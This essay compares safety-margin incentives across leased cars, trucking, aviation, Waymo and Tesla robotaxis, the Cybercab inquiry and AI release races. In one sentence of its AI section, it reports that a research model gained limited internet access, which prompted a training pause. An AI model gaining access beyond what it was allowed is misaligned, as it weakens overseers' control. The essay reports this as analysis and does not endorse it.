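These results favour owners over lessees, but they don't show that private cars are safer than fleets. The lessees drove badly because they did not bear the full cost of damage to the car. When Waymo owns a car that its own software drives, Waymo bears that cost itself. With a privately owned Cybercab, Tesla's software does the driving but the customer pays for the damage, so the problem returns.

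*The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance* (Britto, Corsi and Grimm, 2010) studied 657 American trucking companies and found that financially stronger firms tended to be safer. Because it compared different firms, good management could explain both the stronger finances and the better safety. *A New Look at the Longitudinal Relationship Between Motor Carrier Financial Performance* partly addressed this problem by following publicly traded carriers over time, and it also found that financial performance affected safety. According to that paper, earlier studies had reached inconsistent results.

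Large trucking fleets seem to have better safety records than midsize ones. FreightWaves' *FMCSA crash data highlights growing safety concerns* (2025) found significantly more crashes per driver at midsize fleets than at larger ones, though it did not adjust for miles driven, and drivers who cover more miles have more chances to crash. But large carriers also have higher driver turnover, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), so more of their drivers will be new to their trucks and routes.

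Closing off one way of cutting safety margins can push people towards another. From December 2017 the United States required most truckers to record their hours electronically, which made it harder to drive longer than the law allows. In 2021 Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller reported that small carriers then obeyed the limits on hours far more often, but that their crashes did not fall and their drivers received more citations for unsafe driving, such as speeding. Drivers apparently drove faster to make up for the hours they could no longer work.

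### Airline, corporate and personal flying

Personal flying in the United States has roughly 20 fatal accidents per million flight hours. Corporate flying, in which a company's paid crew flies its staff, has about one, though the rate varies a lot from year to year because there are so few fatal accidents. On large US airlines, three accidents killed passengers between 2010 and January 2025 in roughly 250 million flight hours, or about 0.01 per million hours. However, the last of the three, a collision with an Army helicopter over Washington, killed 67 people.

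By these figures, an hour of personal flying is more than a thousand times as likely to end in a fatal accident as an hour on an airliner. Much of the gap comes from factors other than who owns the aircraft. An airline captain normally has at least 1,500 hours of experience, a second pilot and regular simulator training, while a private pilot can qualify with 40 hours and fly alone. Airliners have at least two engines and can usually climb above bad weather, whereas many private aircraft have one piston engine and are decades old. Private pilots also land on short grass strips with no control tower. Accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so a rate per hour favours airlines, whose flights are longer.

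Corporate flying helps separate these causes. The company generally owns the aircraft, sells no tickets and follows many of the same basic operating rules as a private pilot, yet its fatal accident rate is about a twentieth of the rate in personal flying. Paid crews, better aircraft and professional maintenance therefore probably explain more of the gap between airlines and personal flying than airline ownership or regulation does. Business owners who fly themselves to meetings make similar trips without a paid crew, and their safety record falls between those of corporate and personal flying.

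### Waymo against human drivers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. They examined about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes at the time, while human drivers often don't report crashes. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

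By that test, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, the true reduction probably lies between 60% and 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, a figure based on two crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

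Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It also reports about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers.

Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they make human drivers look more than five times as dangerous. Waymo's injury rate would still be 47% lower in San Francisco against the smaller figure, and 55% lower across all its cities. This comparison is harsh on Waymo,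 because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while the smaller figure includes only those in police reports. Waymo's cars therefore very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the advantage could be well below 82%.

A rate per mile also makes a robotaxi look safer than a rate per passenger mile would, because it counts miles driven empty. In the insurance institute's study, 48% of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside. If a robotaxi drives two miles for each mile with a passenger, a 68% advantage per mile shrinks to 36% per passenger mile. In February, Fortune quoted the transport researcher David Zipper, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The insurance institute's study answers much of that question for Waymo, but only per mile and only on surface streets.

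Crash figures also omit close calls, such as Waymo's illegal passes of school buses. A fleet can use up much of its safety margin before its crash rate rises. The company's comparison leaves out freeways.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla's record is shorter and harder to interpret. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), its robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in Austin in about their first eight months, with human safety monitors aboard. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put the distance driven at an estimated 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles, and compared this rate with Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

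Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla gave investors those figures in July. Federal data list about three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so the claim depends heavily on what Tesla counts as "notable". *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) notes that in both crashes from mid-June to mid-July, a human driver had hit a stationary Tesla. That distinction is fair to Tesla, but the usual benchmarks for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

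*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes over nearly two million miles up to the end of September, including 15 in August and September. It argues that crashes are growing faster than miles, but the available figures suggest the opposite for driverless cars. There was roughly one crash every 40,000 to 50,000 miles up to July, if Tesla's July mileage is right, and about one every 100,000 miles after that.

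| Record | Distance | What it counts | Robotaxi rate per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2021–24 (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 million miles | Crashes a reasonable person would report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Waymo to June 2026 (Waymo) | 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Tesla with monitors, to early 2026 (EVXL) | 800,000 miles, estimated | All reported crashes | 17.5 | 4.4, from Tesla |
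| Tesla without monitors, to September 2026 (Motorhead) | Nearly 2 million miles | All reported crashes | About 12 | None directly comparable |

The Tesla and Waymo rows count different things, so they don't show that Tesla crashes nine times as often. Human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles. Tesla's driverless cars would match that rate if 29% of their reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Teoh and colleagues found that only 22% of earlier robotaxi crashes met that standard. Tesla's share is probably higher than that, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial bumps in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began. Tesla's cars may therefore be somewhat worse than human drivers or about as good, but these figures don't suggest that they match Waymo's.

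Remote driving is a clearer weakness. The newsletter Motorhead found five reports in which a Tesla employee was steering the robotaxi remotely when it crashed. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers about 1,000 vehicles and concerns how Tesla certified that a car with no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors meets federal safety standards.

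American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks afterwards. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. One concerned a standard that requires a foot control to operate the brakes. Another concerned whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the Cybercab. Tesla wanted eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of Tesla's answer is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential business information.

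The investigation concerns legal compliance, and a car can violate the brake-pedal rule and still stop well. NHTSA has begun work on eight changes to its standards, including one to the brake-pedal rule, but the existing rules remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Tesla could have applied for an exemption, but these exemptions normally cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year and take time to obtain. Zoox also certified a robotaxi without manual controls. After a long investigation, it accepted an exemption in 2025 and agreed to stop claiming that the vehicle met the standards.

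Tesla avoided both the wait and the limit on numbers by self-certifying the car. It aimed to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, while the investigation was still open, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). If NHTSA then finds that the cars do not comply, Tesla may have to deal with private owners as well as its own fleet.

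There is little evidence about how Cybercabs behave on the road. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, gives a total of eight crashes in about two months of service, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. A petition also alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, including Cybercabs, speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as supporting evidence and no crashes or injuries. The agency has agreed only to decide whether the petition deserves an investigation.

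### Release races between AI developers

An AI developer can cut its safety margin by releasing a model before testing is finished. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. The Raines' lawsuit over their son's death alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into a week to launch before a Google product.

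Delaying a model's release is expensive if customers won't wait for it. Suppose two developers each expect their next model to earn $10 billion a year, and each could spend two more months testing it. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it loses a tenth of its customers to the other, worth $1 billion a year. Each has a reason to release early whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both waited.

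*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a harsher version of this race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the teams know one another's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability. A lead of 0.3 therefore gives a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives 10%.

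The model overstates the usual danger of racing because it assumes that one team wins everything. A chatbot company that releases two months late normally stays in business. The model still shows why a close race is dangerous, and why learning that a rival has nearly caught up can make a developer less careful. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote a similar possibility into its safety framework, which allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

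OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a leading developer can pause briefly without losing its position. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company remained among the leading developers afterwards.

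The direct cost of such a pause can be modest. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of computers that last five years. Leaving them all idle for 11 days would waste about $120 million, and the developer could reduce that loss by using many of them to serve customers. But the September pause followed an incident that OpenAI could hardly ignore. Pausing is harder when nothing has visibly gone wrong and a competitor is about to release a better model.

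Laboratory leaders have therefore asked for limits that would apply to all developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Under such a rule, a developer that waited would not lose customers to one that didn't, at least within the countries that adopted it. A private agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, which is another reason to involve governments.

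David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit. A risk assessment that costs $50 million would take 0.25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. A compulsory wait for everyone would also help the leading companies stay ahead.

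How far the charge holds depends on which developers have to wait. If the wait applied only to the most capable models, it would fall mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and smaller competitors could use the time to catch up. The rule would protect the leaders much more if every new developer had to complete the same assessments before training a modest model. Established airlines also benefit from rules that make it expensive to start a rival, but few passengers would want the FAA to drop its maintenance requirements for that reason.

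A common limit also needs a measure that companies cannot easily manipulate. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score. Developers would have a reason to speed up work that the rule did not measure, just as the truckers drove faster when they could no longer drive longer.
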